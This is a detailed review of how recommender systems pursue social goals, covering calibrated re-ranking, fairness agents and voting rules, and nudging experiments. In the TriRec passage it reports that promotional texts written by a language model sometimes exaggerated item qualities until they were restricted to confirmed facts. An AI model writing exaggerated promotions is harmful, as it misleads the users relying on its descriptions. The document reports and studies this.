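| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

The first 60% of the reduction in divergence lowered recall by only 5%, but getting as close as possible to the target lowered it by more than half. The trade-off was easier with longer lists. With 50 recommendations, *λ* = 0.9 cut divergence by two-thirds and recall by less than 1%.

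Part of this loss arises because recall counts every correct film in the list, although most people watch only one film in an evening. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) analyzes the case where the user picks only the best film. Suppose a user wants romance tonight with probability 0.7 and action with probability 0.3, and films of the unwanted genre are worth nothing. Each romance film then adds 0.7 to the list's expected total value and each action film adds 0.3, so a list of ten films that maximizes this total contains only romance.

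If only the best film counts, each further film of a genre adds less. The paper assumes that film values follow an exponential distribution, so the *k*-th film of a genre raises the expected value of the best one in that genre by 1/*k* units. The seventh romance film then adds 0.7/7 = 0.1 and the third action film adds 0.3/3 = 0.1, while an eighth romance film would add only 0.7/8 = 0.0875. The best list therefore has seven romance films and three action films, the same as Steck's calibrated list.

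The same arithmetic suggests that even a target the user didn't choose can leave them only slightly worse off. An equal split would give this user about 3% less than the best list, and 11% more than ten romance films. Real tastes may not follow these assumptions, but the example shows that how much users lose to a social goal depends on how one measures what they get.

Evidence from real use is scarce. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach found that 88% of the papers relied on offline tests and only one reported a field test. According to the University of Bergen, the researchers in that test worked with the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2 on its film streaming service for four months. Their method reduced the bias towards popular films and kept users as engaged as before. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach take this as a sign that the trade-off may not always exist in practice. However, the method matched each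 user's past share of popular films, so the result is little evidence of how users would respond to a target they resist.

### NAILS: changing the mix without retraining

A newspaper may care more about the mix it shows its readership as a whole than about each reader's history. Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, some of whom work for the publisher of Ekstra Bladet, designed NAILS for such cases in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*. In statistics, "label shift" means that some classes become more common while the contents of each class stay the same.

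The recommender supplies *p(i | u)*, the probability that user *u* reads item *i*. Each item has a category *c*, such as news. Averaging the model's probabilities over all users gives its overall mix *p(c)*, and the editor supplies a target mix *p̃(c)*. The derivation has four steps:

1. In the original model, the joint probability of a category, an item and a user is *p(c | i) p(i | u) p(u)*.
2. Dividing this by *p(c)* gives *p(i, u | c)*, which describes who reads what within a category. NAILS assumes that this stays the same when the mix changes.
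3. Multiplying by *p̃(c)* gives a new joint probability whose overall mix is the target.
4. Adding up the categories and dividing by the user's new probability *p̃(u)* gives the corrected probability for each item.

The result is

*p̃(i | u)* ∝ *p(i | u)* × Σ *p(c | i)* *p̃(c)* / *p(c)*

where the sum runs over the categories and the sign ∝ means that the values still have to be scaled to add up to 1. If every article belongs to exactly one category, the sum is a single weight, *p̃(c)/p(c)*. A category that the model shows half as often as the editor wants gets a weight of 2.

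Suppose the model's overall mix is 30% news and 70% entertainment, and the target is 50% each. News gets a weight of 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 and entertainment 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. For the reader from the CaliRec example, this gives:

| | Original probability | Weight | Product | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment A | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.357 | 0.39 |
| Entertainment B | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.214 | 0.24 |
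| News | 0.20 | 1.67 | 0.333 | 0.37 |

The products add up to 0.905, and dividing by this sum gives the last column. The news item rises from third place to second.

An editor can soften the correction with a mixing parameter *λ* between 0 and 1:

*p̃_λ(i | u)* = *λ p̃(i | u)* + (1 − *λ*) *p(i | u)*

In the example, the news item overtakes Entertainment B once *λ* exceeds about 0.43, whereas with CaliRec a *λ* of only 0.05 was enough. CaliRec takes the list so far into account and strongly favours news when it is missing. NAILS gives a news item the same weight whether the list already has nine news items or none, so it takes little computation. To choose ten articles from 155, CaliRec compares about 1,500 possible additions for every reader, while NAILS adjusts 155 probabilities and sorts them.

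The correction reaches the target only approximately. In theory, a shift towards news would also make news readers a larger part of the readership, so *p(u)* would change. NAILS keeps *p(u)* fixed because the newspaper still has the same readers. Suppose half of the readers have a 20% probability of reading news and half have 40%, which gives the overall 30%. After the correction they have 37% and 61%, an average of 48.9% instead of the target of 50%. The error grows as readers differ more. If half of them had a probability of zero and the rest 60%, the corrected average would be only 39%, because no weight can raise a probability of zero.

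### How NAILS and CaliRec compared on real data

Kruse and colleagues tested both methods on data from Ekstra Bladet, with NRMS as the underlying model. They compared the ten articles each method chose for each reader with two targets. The "editorial" target was the mix of categories among the available articles, and the uniform target gave every category the same share. The editorial target is only a proxy for what editors want, because they may publish twenty short match reports for every investigation without considering sport twenty times as important.

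NAILS has a deterministic version, which shows the articles with the highest corrected probabilities, and a stochastic version, which draws articles at random according to those probabilities. The table shows each method at the *λ* that brought it closest to the target. Divergence is averaged over individual readers' lists, and coverage is the share of the 155 available articles that appeared in at least one reader's list.

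| | Editorial target: divergence | Editorial target: coverage | Uniform target: divergence | Uniform target: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.80 | 88.4% | 4.87 | 88.4% |
| Deterministic NAILS | 3.42 | 92.3% | 3.16 | 85.8% |
| Stochastic NAILS | 2.03 | 100% | 2.51 | 100% |
| CaliRec | 0.50 | 85.2% | 0.03 | 77.4% |

Deterministic NAILS reduced the lists' divergence from the editorial target only modestly, from 3.80 to 3.42, while CaliRec reached 0.50. A divergence above 3 means that the typical list still lacked whole categories, since a list of ten with at least one article from each category would score below 1. However, NAILS covered 143 of the 155 articles, compared with 137 before the correction and 132 for CaliRec.

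This advantage held only partly for the uniform target. Deterministic NAILS did best at *λ* = 0.3, and both its divergence and its coverage got worse beyond that, probably because rare categories get very large weights. If opinion pieces had 3% of the model's probability and the target gave them 12.5%, each would count about four times as much, and a few of them could crowd out everything else.

Under the editorial target, little of the stochastic version's large advantage over the deterministic one comes from the correction. Drawing articles at random from the uncorrected model already gave a divergence of 2.06. Steck explains that sampling helps because an article type with a 37% chance of coming first, such as news, will come first for some readers, while a fixed ranking always puts the most likely item on top. Sampling also puts some unlikely articles near the top, which lowers accuracy.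 Kruse and colleagues measured accuracy only for the deterministic version, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost with full coverage.

The results differ when all readers' lists are pooled. Deterministic NAILS reduced the pooled mix's divergence from the editorial target from 0.277 to 0.054, while CaliRec reduced it only to 0.241. Pooled results can differ from individual ones because imbalances in readers' lists can cancel out. If one reader gets only news and another only entertainment, their combined lists show an even mix, although neither reader gets one. CaliRec's remaining errors probably went in the same direction in most lists, so pooling did not remove them.

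Which figure matters depends on the norm. A publisher that owes each section a fair share of its traffic can look at the pooled mix, but one that wants every citizen to see some political news has to look at each reader's mix, and by that standard deterministic NAILS did poorly. *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention* (2023) argues that a list should be balanced within each session, because a user may leave after one bad session, before the long-run average can help. The argument is about users' own interests, but it applies at least as well to a civic goal, since a reader who never sees political news gains nothing when others see it.

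The effect on accuracy also depended on the target. AUC rose with both methods under the editorial target, slightly more with NAILS, and generally fell under the uniform target, staying roughly between 0.58 and 0.62. The rise may have occurred because the model had overestimated readers' interest in some categories and the editorial mix corrected this. A social goal can therefore be pursued without reducing accuracy. Like other offline tests, this one doesn't show how readers would respond, and Kruse and colleagues leave live tests to future work.

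### What a category target cannot express

NAILS multiplies the probability of every article in a category by the same number, whether the article is accurate or invented, so the order within the category never changes. Suppose that, for one reader, a celebrity court case has a probability of 0.06 and a report on hospital waiting times has a probability of 0.02, and both are labelled as news. A weight of 1.67 raises these to 0.10 and 0.033 before scaling. The court case is still three times as likely, and it will get the first of the extra places for news.

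CaliRec has a similar limitation. It can meet a target of 50% news with any news articles, and it prioritises those with the highest predicted scores. If the model gives higher scores to sensational stories, an editor who asks for more news will mostly get more sensational news.

A target for another attribute would help if someone could label the articles for it. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach mention one method that calibrates for quality by dividing items into high and normal quality. NAILS could in principle handle accuracy too. Setting the target share of false articles to zero would give them zero weight, which turns the soft correction into a hard constraint. But someone would then have to decide which articles are false before readers see them, which is much harder than telling sport from politics.

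Attributes without a target can also stay unbalanced. When *Informfully Recommenders* re-ranked the Danish lists to balance parties and sentiment, the imbalance between topic categories hardly changed (0.791 before and 0.798 after).

A fixed mix also doesn't adjust to events. On election night, a target of 20% politics would hold back stories that most readers want and perhaps need. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach warn that calibration in news may suppress trending content. A target based on the articles currently available, like the editorial one above, would partly adapt, because editors publish more about politics that night.

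The doctoral thesis *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* concludes that technical systems are unlikely ever to capture abstract norms perfectly. It recommends simplifications that everyone in the organisation understands and accepts. For a newspaper with a category target, this would at least mean telling the editors that the system balances category labels, and having someone read the articles that fill the extra places.

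## How can several social goals share one list?

The re-ranking methods described so far steer a list towards one target mix. Many organisations have several social goals, which can differ in kind. *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice* (Aird, Farastu and colleagues) gives the example of a news site with two goals. Over time, readers should see articles from all parts of their region, rural as well as urban, and each day's headlines should show a range of viewpoints. The site can make up for a mostly urban week the week after, but it can't make up later for a one-sided front page on the eve of an election.

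### Why a fixed formula falls short

The simplest way to combine goals is a weighted sum, as in the journey planner. The news site could add 0.2 to the score of every rural article. Like a category weight in NAILS, this bonus would stay the same whether rural stories already filled the list, as they might during a flood, or none appeared. *Recommendation Fairness* (2021) concludes that a fixed linear mix of stakeholders' fairness measures is probably too crude for fairness that changes over time.

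How much pursuing a goal worsens recommendations also depends on the user. Aird and colleagues have worked with Kiva, a non-profit website where people lend small sums to borrowers, mostly in developing countries. Kiva's mission includes financial inclusion, so it wants all borrowers to have a fair chance of funding. A lender who has funded loans on four continents may be happy to consider a country that others neglect, but one who has only supported farmers in Peru probably won't be. A formula that gives the goal equal weight for both lenders makes the second lender's list worse and does little to help the neglected country.

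Planning everyone's lists in advance doesn't solve this problem. Kiva could compute a balanced set of lists overnight, but only some lenders will visit the next day. Aird, All and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF*, point out that those lenders' lists may contain few of the loans that need attention.

### Fairness agents

The same research group developed SCRUF-D, which stands for Social Choice for Recommendation Under Fairness – Dynamic. Social choice is the study of rules, such as voting rules, that combine many preferences into one decision. SCRUF-D represents each goal by a fairness agent, a software component with three parts:

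- **A fairness measure** rates recent recommendations from 0 (completely unfair) to 1 (goal met).
- **A compatibility measure** rates from 0 to 1 how receptive the current user is likely to be to the items the agent promotes.
- **A ranking** orders the items by how much they would help the goal.

These agents are not language models. *Robin Burke on Social Choice for Fair Recommendations*, a 2026 blog post about one of the developers, notes that the research predates much of the current enthusiasm for language-model agents.

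Each agent can measure fairness in its own way. On the news site, one could average the rural share over a month while another checked the viewpoints in each day's headlines. SCRUF-D uses only the resulting numbers, so it has to assume that a 0.4 from one agent is as serious as a 0.4 from another.

The 2023 tests on Kiva data had two agents. One promoted loans from the 16 countries with the lowest funding rates, with a target of 20% of the recommendations. The other promoted a size category that made up about 4% of loans, with a target of 30%. Each agent calculated fairness as its loans' share of the last 100 users' lists divided by its target, capped at 1. For example, if loans from the 16 countries filled 8% of the places, the country agent's fairness would be 0.08/0.20, or 0.4, and if loans of the promoted size filled 27%, the size agent's fairness would be 0.27/0.30, or 0.9.

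Compatibility depended on the entropy of a lender's past loans, a measure of how varied they were. On a scale where an even split between promoted and other loans scores 1, a lender with 11% promoted loans would score 0.5. A lender who has never funded a promoted loan would score 0, as would one who has funded only promoted loans and therefore needs no encouragement.

### Which agent gets which user?

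When a user arrives, an allocation rule decides which agents can influence the list. Aird and colleagues compared three:

- **Least fair** picks the agent with the lowest fairness, whoever the user is.
- **Lottery** draws one agent at random. Its chance is proportional to (1 − fairness) × compatibility².
- **Weighted** includes all the agents and uses the lottery chances as their weights.

Suppose the new lender has a compatibility of 0.5 with the country agent and 1.0 with the size agent:

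| | Country agent | Size agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 1 − fairness | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Compatibility squared | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Chance in the lottery | 60% | 40% |

The least-fair rule would pick the country agent every time. Without squaring, the lottery would give it a 75% chance, so squaring makes the lender's tastes count for more. An agent whose goal is fully met cannot win the lottery, because 1 − fairness is then zero.

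If one agent's fairness improves slowly, the least-fair rule can keep allocating that agent to every user, so the other agents get none. In one simulated stream of users, the first group had little interest in the items of the agent with the lowest fairness. The rule still allocated that agent to them instead of the other one, whose items they would have liked. It ended with greater fairness than the weighted rule but substantially lower accuracy.

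### Merging the rankings

The next step combines the chosen agent's ranking with the recommender's, which always takes part. Three of the rules are:

- **Rescoring** adds a fixed bonus to the recommender's score for each item the agent promotes. If several agents take part, each bonus is multiplied by the agent's weight.
- **Borda** ignores the scores and gives points by rank. In a list of three, the first item gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. The rule multiplies the points from each ranking by that ranking's weight and adds them up.
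- **Copeland** compares the items in pairs. An item gets a point for each comparison in which the rankings that favour it have more weight, and half a point for a tie.

Suppose the lottery has picked the country agent and there are three loans. The recommender gives loan A a score of 0.9, loan B 0.3 and loan C 0.2. Only B comes from one of the 16 countries. The agent ranks B first, C second and A last, because lenders fund A's country most often. The bonus is 0.5, and the weights are 0.6 for the recommender's ranking and 0.4 for the agent's, as in *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (Aird, Štefancová and colleagues, 2024).

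| | Recommender's score | Rescoring | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan A | 0.9 | **0.9** | 1.2 | **2** |
| Loan B | 0.3 | 0.8 | **1.4** | 1 |
| Loan C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

Borda puts B first, while rescoring keeps A first because A's lead of 0.6 is larger than the bonus. If A led by only 0.4, rescoring would also put B first, but the Borda points would stay the same.

Copeland reproduces the recommender's ranking, because the recommender's weight of 0.6 beats the agent's 0.4 in every comparison. If the weights were swapped, it would reproduce the agent's ranking instead. With a single agent that ranks every item, Copeland cannot blend the two rankings.

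This also explains why weighted allocation had little effect when combined with Copeland in the 2023 tests. Suppose the recommender has a weight of 0.45 and the agents share 0.55. Under the lottery, one agent gets the whole 0.55 and wins every comparison on which it has a preference. Under the weighted rule, the country agent gets 0.33 and the size agent 0.22, so neither can beat the recommender unless both favour the same loan, which they rarely did in the tests. Splitting the weight affected Borda and rescoring less because they add up the agents' contributions.

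### What the experiments found

In the 2023 comparison on the Kiva data, Rescoring was the most accurate rule and improved fairness least, Copeland was usually the least accurate and improved fairness most, and Borda came in between. But both agents used the same definition of fairness, so the study did not test whether the architecture can combine different kinds of goal.

In 2024 experiments, Aird, Štefancová and colleagues ran three agents, each with its own definition of fairness, on the MovieLens film ratings and on microlending data. On the microlending data, rescoring reached more than 0.9 on a summary of the agents' fairness, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. The summary resembles an average but is lower when the agents' scores are uneven. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 have an average of 0.75 but a summary of 0.69. A summary above 0.9 therefore suggests that no goal was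 badly neglected. Accuracy was low when the allocation rule ignored compatibility, which suggests that it matters which users see the promoted items.

These offline results show that the system can give neglected loans more places in the lists, but not that lenders would fund them. The agents also covered only fairness to suppliers, here borrowers and film-makers. None checked whether the adjustments burden some users more than others. That is likely when compatibility guides the allocation, because lenders with varied tastes get most of the adjusted lists. The 2023 paper suggests adding an agent that tracks how much each user's list changes and tries to even out the changes across users.

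The researchers chose the fairness measures without input from the stakeholders. They also tested only two or three agents at a time, although they expect Kiva to need five to ten.

SCRUF-D also takes work to set up. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (Cissé and Mouhoub, 2026) calls this line of research its most direct conceptual competitor but leaves it out of the experiments. Including it would have required designing and calibrating a measure for each concern, and the voting between agents, separately for each of four datasets.

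### Language models as representatives

SCRUF-D's agents represent concerns such as "fund neglected countries". *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that domain experts select these concerns, and suggests that each agent could instead represent a group of stakeholders. Language models make this easier to attempt because a designer can describe a group's aims in ordinary words rather than write a formula.

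*Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework of this kind. Users, providers and third parties would each have at least one agent to represent them. For a trip to a city, the user's agent might look for places that suit the traveller, the providers' agent for small hotels that few people see, and the third parties' agent for ways to avoid overcrowding. Each agent would produce a ranked list, with reasons if appropriate, and a voting rule such as Borda or Copeland would merge the lists. Not every agent has to be a language model. An ordinary recommender could represent the user if it already works well.

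The agents could instead negotiate in conversation until they agree. Forster and colleagues prefer voting because earlier research found that such conversations can favour the agent that speaks first or more articulately, and can settle on wrong answers. With a voting rule, an auditor can calculate how much each list contributed to the result. The framework would also hide each agent's instructions from the others, since seeing them could encourage strategic behaviour.

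Nobody has tested the whole framework, but there is some evidence on parts of it. Forster and colleagues cite Collab-Rec, a tourism system with separate language-model agents for personalisation, popularity and sustainability. Its developers found that how they combined the agents' proposals strongly affected how stable the results were and how often the agents invented things. In a study on education, a language model that mediated between stakeholders could favour marginalised groups, while numerical aggregation tended to favour overall utility. That study tried only one aggregation rule, so the difference may not hold for others.

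*From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related system for job matching, which would merge rankings from a candidate agent, a company agent and a regulator agent. If a fairness measure crossed a set threshold, the system would try other allocation and merging rules before showing the list. It would only log smaller deviations. This design combines a vote with a hard constraint, but it too remains untested.

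### TriRec and its comparison with SCRUF-D

TriRec, introduced in *Breaking User-Centric Agency* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has been tested more. It is designed to serve users, items and the platform in two stages. In the first stage, a language model writes a short promotion of each item for the particular user. For the same CD player, it might write about sound quality for a musician and easy controls for an older person. A language model then uses these texts to score the items for the user. In the second stage, the platform re-ranks the list using relevance, expected clicks and the exposure each item has already had.

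Items cannot bid for a better place, because the researchers feared that bidding would encourage exaggeration and make the results hard to audit. The promotions can still be exaggerated. When the researchers restricted the texts to facts they could confirm in the catalogue, strong exaggeration fell to 0.5% on one dataset and 2.0% on another, and about nine-tenths of the accuracy gain remained.

Instead of voting, TriRec has a second stage that applies a formula. The designers set the formula's weights by hand, but TriRec's record of past exposure lets it respond to changes. Gong and colleagues compared TriRec with SCRUF-D offline, with 2,000 users per dataset. Each system had to rank ten items, one of which the user had chosen. Accuracy is nDCG for the first five places, and a lower unfairness score is better.

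| | SCRUF-D: accuracy | TriRec: accuracy | SCRUF-D: unfairness | TriRec: unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDs and vinyl | 0.258 | 0.499 | 0.151 | 0.159 |
| Films and TV | 0.308 | 0.501 | 0.239 | 0.226 |
| Young-adult books | 0.265 | 0.635 | 0.639 | 0.507 |
| Games | 0.323 | 0.477 | 0.491 | 0.359 |

TriRec was far more accurate than SCRUF-D on all four datasets and fairer on three. But the comparison is weak evidence of whether voting is a good way to combine goals. Randomly ordering the ten items would give an average accuracy of about 0.295, so SCRUF-D did worse than chance on two datasets and barely better on the others. SCRUF-D also ran without a language model, whereas much of TriRec's accuracy came from one. TriRec's accuracy on the CD data fell to 0.338 when its first stage was removed.

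Even that reduced version was more accurate than SCRUF-D and had a lower unfairness score (0.130), so the language model doesn't explain the whole difference. But TriRec's second stage directly minimises the unfairness measure used in the test. A more informative experiment would give both systems the same list from the language model and the same fairness goal.

The measure is also debatable. It sorts items into eight groups by past popularity and compares each group's share of exposure with its share in the training data. If the most popular group had 60% of past exposure, it must get 60% again for a perfect score. That prevents the recommender from making the concentration worse, but a platform that considers the old distribution unfair would need a different target.

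In a test with 50 candidates per user, TriRec's personalised promotions raised the share of top-ranked exposure going to items with no previous exposure by 43.6%. The second stage helped less consistently. It increased the share of such items by more than one percentage point on the CD and film data, hardly changed it for books, and slightly reduced it for games.

### What voting theory can and cannot settle

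With so many ways to merge rankings, one might hope that theory could identify the best. Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out a perfect one. If there are at least three options, no rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the result ranks A above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each individual ranks those two.
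- No single individual's preferences always decide the result.

In the three-loan example, Borda put B ahead of A by 1.4 to 1.2. Suppose loan C, which came last, is funded and leaves the site. The recommender still prefers A and the agent still prefers B, but each now gives 1 point to its first choice and 0 to its second, so A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Removing C has reversed the order of A and B, so Borda breaks the second condition. Copeland breaks the third when the recommender has a weight of 0.6, because the recommender's ranking always decides the result.

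Rescoring avoids the theorem because it uses scores, not just rankings. But someone has to decide how many points of predicted interest a place on the list for a neglected country is worth.

Voting rules don't automatically protect minorities either. Cissé and Mouhoub tested several on data about computer science authors, and the Borda-based rules recommended no women. Forster, Autischer and colleagues note that rules based on pairwise majorities favour options with majority support, while Borda tends to leave more room for niche aims. A designer who cares about a small group therefore has a reason to prefer one rule over another, but that reason comes from the designer's values, not from voting theory.

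The same applies to weights. In SCRUF-D, the allocation rule divides influence among the fairness agents, but the designers set the recommender's overall weight by hand. Aird and colleagues suggest that a system could learn this weight from experience. It would still need a definition of success that states how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in fairness. According to the blog post on Burke's work, SCRUF-D makes the political part of fairness more visible but does not solve it.

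When a language model merges people's preferences, the choice of how to weigh them can become invisible again. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three models the ratings of two people who had to agree on one of five options. In one case, they rated option C at 1 and 9, and option D at 4 and 4. C has the higher total, but D is better for the less satisfied person. When the request didn't mention a rule, the models just picked an option in 93% to 98% of such conflicts. When the users said they wanted to decide the trade-off themselves, the models almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked them to choose.

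All three models applied either rule without error when told which one to use. When left to choose on artificial ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the option with the highest total in 79% of conflicts, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 81% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 53%. Repeating an identical request that named no rule changed the choice in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. An operator who wants the same trade-off every time would have to specify the rule.

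## How can people be brought to accept a recommendation that serves others?

The ranking methods in the previous sections determine what a recommender shows, but users decide whether to follow it. In the journey example, cycling at night suits the neighbours and the city but gives the user a more tiring trip. If most users drive anyway, the street stays as noisy as before. Drivers whom an app sends to the slower of two roads have a similar reason to ignore its advice.

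### Incentives and rationales

To make such suggestions more acceptable, Taylor and colleagues would attach an incentive and a rationale to each one.

An incentive can appeal to an intrinsic motive, such as interest in the activity, or an extrinsic one, such as money or social approval. Because people's motives differ, the system might offer one user a voucher and show another how their trips affect congestion. Taylor and colleagues also mention sanctions that work through guilt, shame or damage to someone's reputation. Publishing users' night drives might be an effective sanction, but few people would keep an app that did this.

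Unlike an advertisement, the rationale has to mention drawbacks as well as benefits. For the night journey, it might read: "Cycling takes 25 minutes, ten more than driving, and there is a hill. Residents have asked for quiet after 22:00."

Payment can weaken other motives, which economists call crowding out. The risk is greatest when many people already comply for free and the payment is temporary. Suppose 30 of 100 drivers cycle at night out of sympathy with the residents, and a voucher persuades 20 more. The scheme looks successful while it runs. But if ten of the original 30 come to see cycling as paid work, they may stop when the vouchers do, along with the 20 newcomers. That would leave 20 cyclists, fewer than at the start. The planner could offer vouchers only to drivers who have refused unpaid suggestions, but drivers who noticed this would have a reason to refuse the unpaid ones.

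The experiments below concern saving energy, eating well and going to bed. All three benefit the users themselves, through lower bills or better health, so users should accept these recommendations more readily than one to ride a bicycle for the sake of strangers.

### Showing people what others do

A cheap incentive is to tell people how their neighbours behave. *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, by Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, reports a field experiment that told households the average energy use in their neighbourhood, a descriptive norm. Heavy users cut back, but households that had been using less than average took the figure as permission to use more, and their use rose. This increase disappeared when the message also conveyed approval of low consumption.

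Recommenders face a further difficulty, because the most useful measures are often rare. Only 13% of Dutch households had solar panels, according to Starke, Willemsen and Snijders (2021), in *Promoting Energy-Efficient Behavior by Depicting Social Norms in a Recommender Interface*, and a message with that figure would hardly persuade anyone. Their solution was to choose a different comparison group. They used the Rasch model, which places people and energy-saving measures on one scale:

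ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *θ* − *δ*

Here *p* is the probability that a person takes a measure, *θ* is the strength of the person's energy-saving attitude, judged by how many measures they already take, and *δ* is the measure's difficulty, judged by how few people take it. Suppose a user has a *θ* of 1, the average customer has a *θ* of 0, and the measure has a *δ* of 1. The system can then describe the same measure in three ways:

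| Comparison group | *θ* | Share who take the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Average customers | 0 | 27% |
| Customers similar to the user | 1 | 50% |
| Customers who do more than the user | 2 | 73% |

Starke and colleagues tested all three with 207 customers of a Dutch energy supplier. Each customer saw nine measures suited to their level and chose the ones they wanted to take. A fourth group saw a score for the energy saved instead of a percentage. None of the percentages increased the number of measures people chose or the total energy these would save.

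Customers selected about 7% of the measures with a figure below 20%, and about 29% of those with a figure above 60%. The percentages may have influenced their choices, but easy measures get higher figures, so people may have picked them because they were easy. Comparison with the fourth group doesn't resolve this, because its scores were highest for measures that save a lot, which tend to take more effort. When the researchers added perceived effort to the analysis, the percentages no longer had a significant effect of their own. However, high figures from more experienced customers made people more willing to choose measures that take effort, which is one sign of a real effect on difficult measures.

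People are poor judges of which messages work. *Using social norms in energy conservation interventions*, a doctoral thesis, reports an experiment with prompts that told people what to do, what not to do, or both. Compliance was 88.1% with the combined prompts and 78.6% with the others. When asked which prompt they would use to influence other people, 80.1% of participants picked the one that had worked least well in the field.

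Selecting a measure is also much easier than carrying it out. Oonk, Starke and Willemsen (2025), in *Goal setting and signposting in a rasch-based recommender system*, gave 202 people 20 recommendations each and asked four weeks later what they had done. Some participants had first set themselves a savings goal, which made no significant difference. The researchers also varied the unit in which the system displayed savings:

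| Unit displayed | Yearly savings selected | Yearly savings from completed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Kilowatt-hours | 3,652 kWh | 334 kWh |
| Euros | 3,620 kWh | 268 kWh |
| Carbon dioxide | 1,782 kWh | 347 kWh |

The group whose display showed carbon dioxide selected half as much as the others but achieved about the same. If the test had measured only selections, this display would have ranked worst. Overall, participants selected 7.5 measures on average and reported completing 2.1.

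Some of that gap is an artefact, because at least 33 participants clicked a button for every item, apparently thinking they had to, and insulating a house takes longer than four weeks. The completed savings are self-reported. Oonk and colleagues also had no group without a recommender, so some participants might have taken the same measures anyway.

### Nudging people towards healthier recipes

A nudge influences a choice without removing any options. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (2020) applies the term to elements of an interface that affect what users choose, and notes that researchers had hardly explored how to combine such nudges with personalised recommendations. For example, a recipe site could recommend dishes a user is likely to enjoy and highlight the healthier ones.

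*Changing Salty Food Preferences with Visual and Textual Explanations* (2021) describes three kinds of food nudge. Cognitive nudges inform people, for instance about nutrients. Affective nudges appeal to feelings, for instance with a happy face on a healthy product. Behavioural nudges change how a shop arranges its options, and offline research found these the most effective. By this definition, moving healthy recipes up the list is also a nudge. The paper also mentions "boosts", which encourage a small change while teaching people about it, so they might make the same choice later without help.

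Explanations can work as cognitive nudges. Musto, in *Tell Me Why*, reports two experiments in which people chose between a healthier recipe and a popular one. In the first, 502 Americans saw three such pairs:

| Explanation | Choices of the healthier recipe |
|---|---|
| None | 38.1% |
| One for each recipe | 43.0% |
| A direct comparison of the two | 51.1% |

Only the comparison made a statistically significant difference. Comparisons of nutrients and of health risks worked best. Comparing the recipes' popularity also increased healthy choices, even though the healthier recipe was usually the less popular one. Perhaps any comparison makes people stop and think.

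In the second experiment, 504 people saw the same pair of recipes twice, first without a comparison and then with one. The comparison led to significantly healthier choices for first courses. The test is demanding because people tend to stick to a choice they have just made. But someone who sees the same two recipes again, now with a note about heart disease, can guess what the researchers hope for.

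Language models can now write such texts for each user. In *Nudging Healthy Choices*, El Majjodi, Starke and colleagues offered 240 people six recipes each, three healthy and three unhealthy. They tested traffic-light nutrition labels, as well as explanations or hashtags written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and found that these nudges helped people choose healthier recipes. As in Musto's experiments, participants only chose recipes on a screen, and the researchers didn't check what they cooked.

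### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

All these experiments treat the recommender as fixed while people respond to it, but on a real platform the recommender also learns from those responses. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report on an attempt by one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, to get users to go to bed.

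The platform asked 28 celebrities, including actors, singers and comedians, to record short videos. In each one, the celebrity spoke to viewers like a friend and told them that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform gave these videos a better chance of appearing in the feeds of a randomly chosen 10% of users. The recommender normally ranks videos by a personal score *f*(user, video, context), and the campaign changed this to

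score = *f*(user, video, context) + *b*

The bonus *b* applied only to sleep reminders between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until the user had received one. The platform kept the size of the bonus secret. The average user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed at most one of them.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treated group with 100,000 from the control group. Only 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder, because many were asleep or had feeds full of higher-scoring videos. In the control group, 2.3% received one without the bonus. During the campaign week, the whole treated group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall.

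These averages include the large majority of users, who never saw a reminder. If the campaign affected people only through the videos, the whole difference comes from the extra 16.2% of users who received one, so the effect on them was about six times the average. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use among these users rose by 93% and total use by 13.5%.

Total use remained 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and then the difference faded. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week, the last the researchers measured.

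Two checks suggest that the bonus caused the increase. The bonus could not affect users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, and their total use did not change. The time people spent watching live streams, which the short-video ranking does not control, did not change either.

### Did the recommender learn from the campaign?

Luo and colleagues attribute the result to what they call forced exploration. Suppose the recommender underestimates how much a user likes celebrity videos. It rarely shows them, so the user has few chances to watch one, and an occasional view is too little evidence to change the ranking. The researchers call this state an inaction zone. The campaign showed the user celebrity videos anyway. If the user watched, the recommender gained evidence of unmet demand and could recommend related videos even after the bonus ended.

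The changes in people's feeds fit this account. The table shows some of the 38 categories, with changes relative to the control group's share:

| Category | Share of control group's feed | Change during campaign | Change in next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Anime | 3.19% | +2.2% | +2.5% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.5% | +0.6% |
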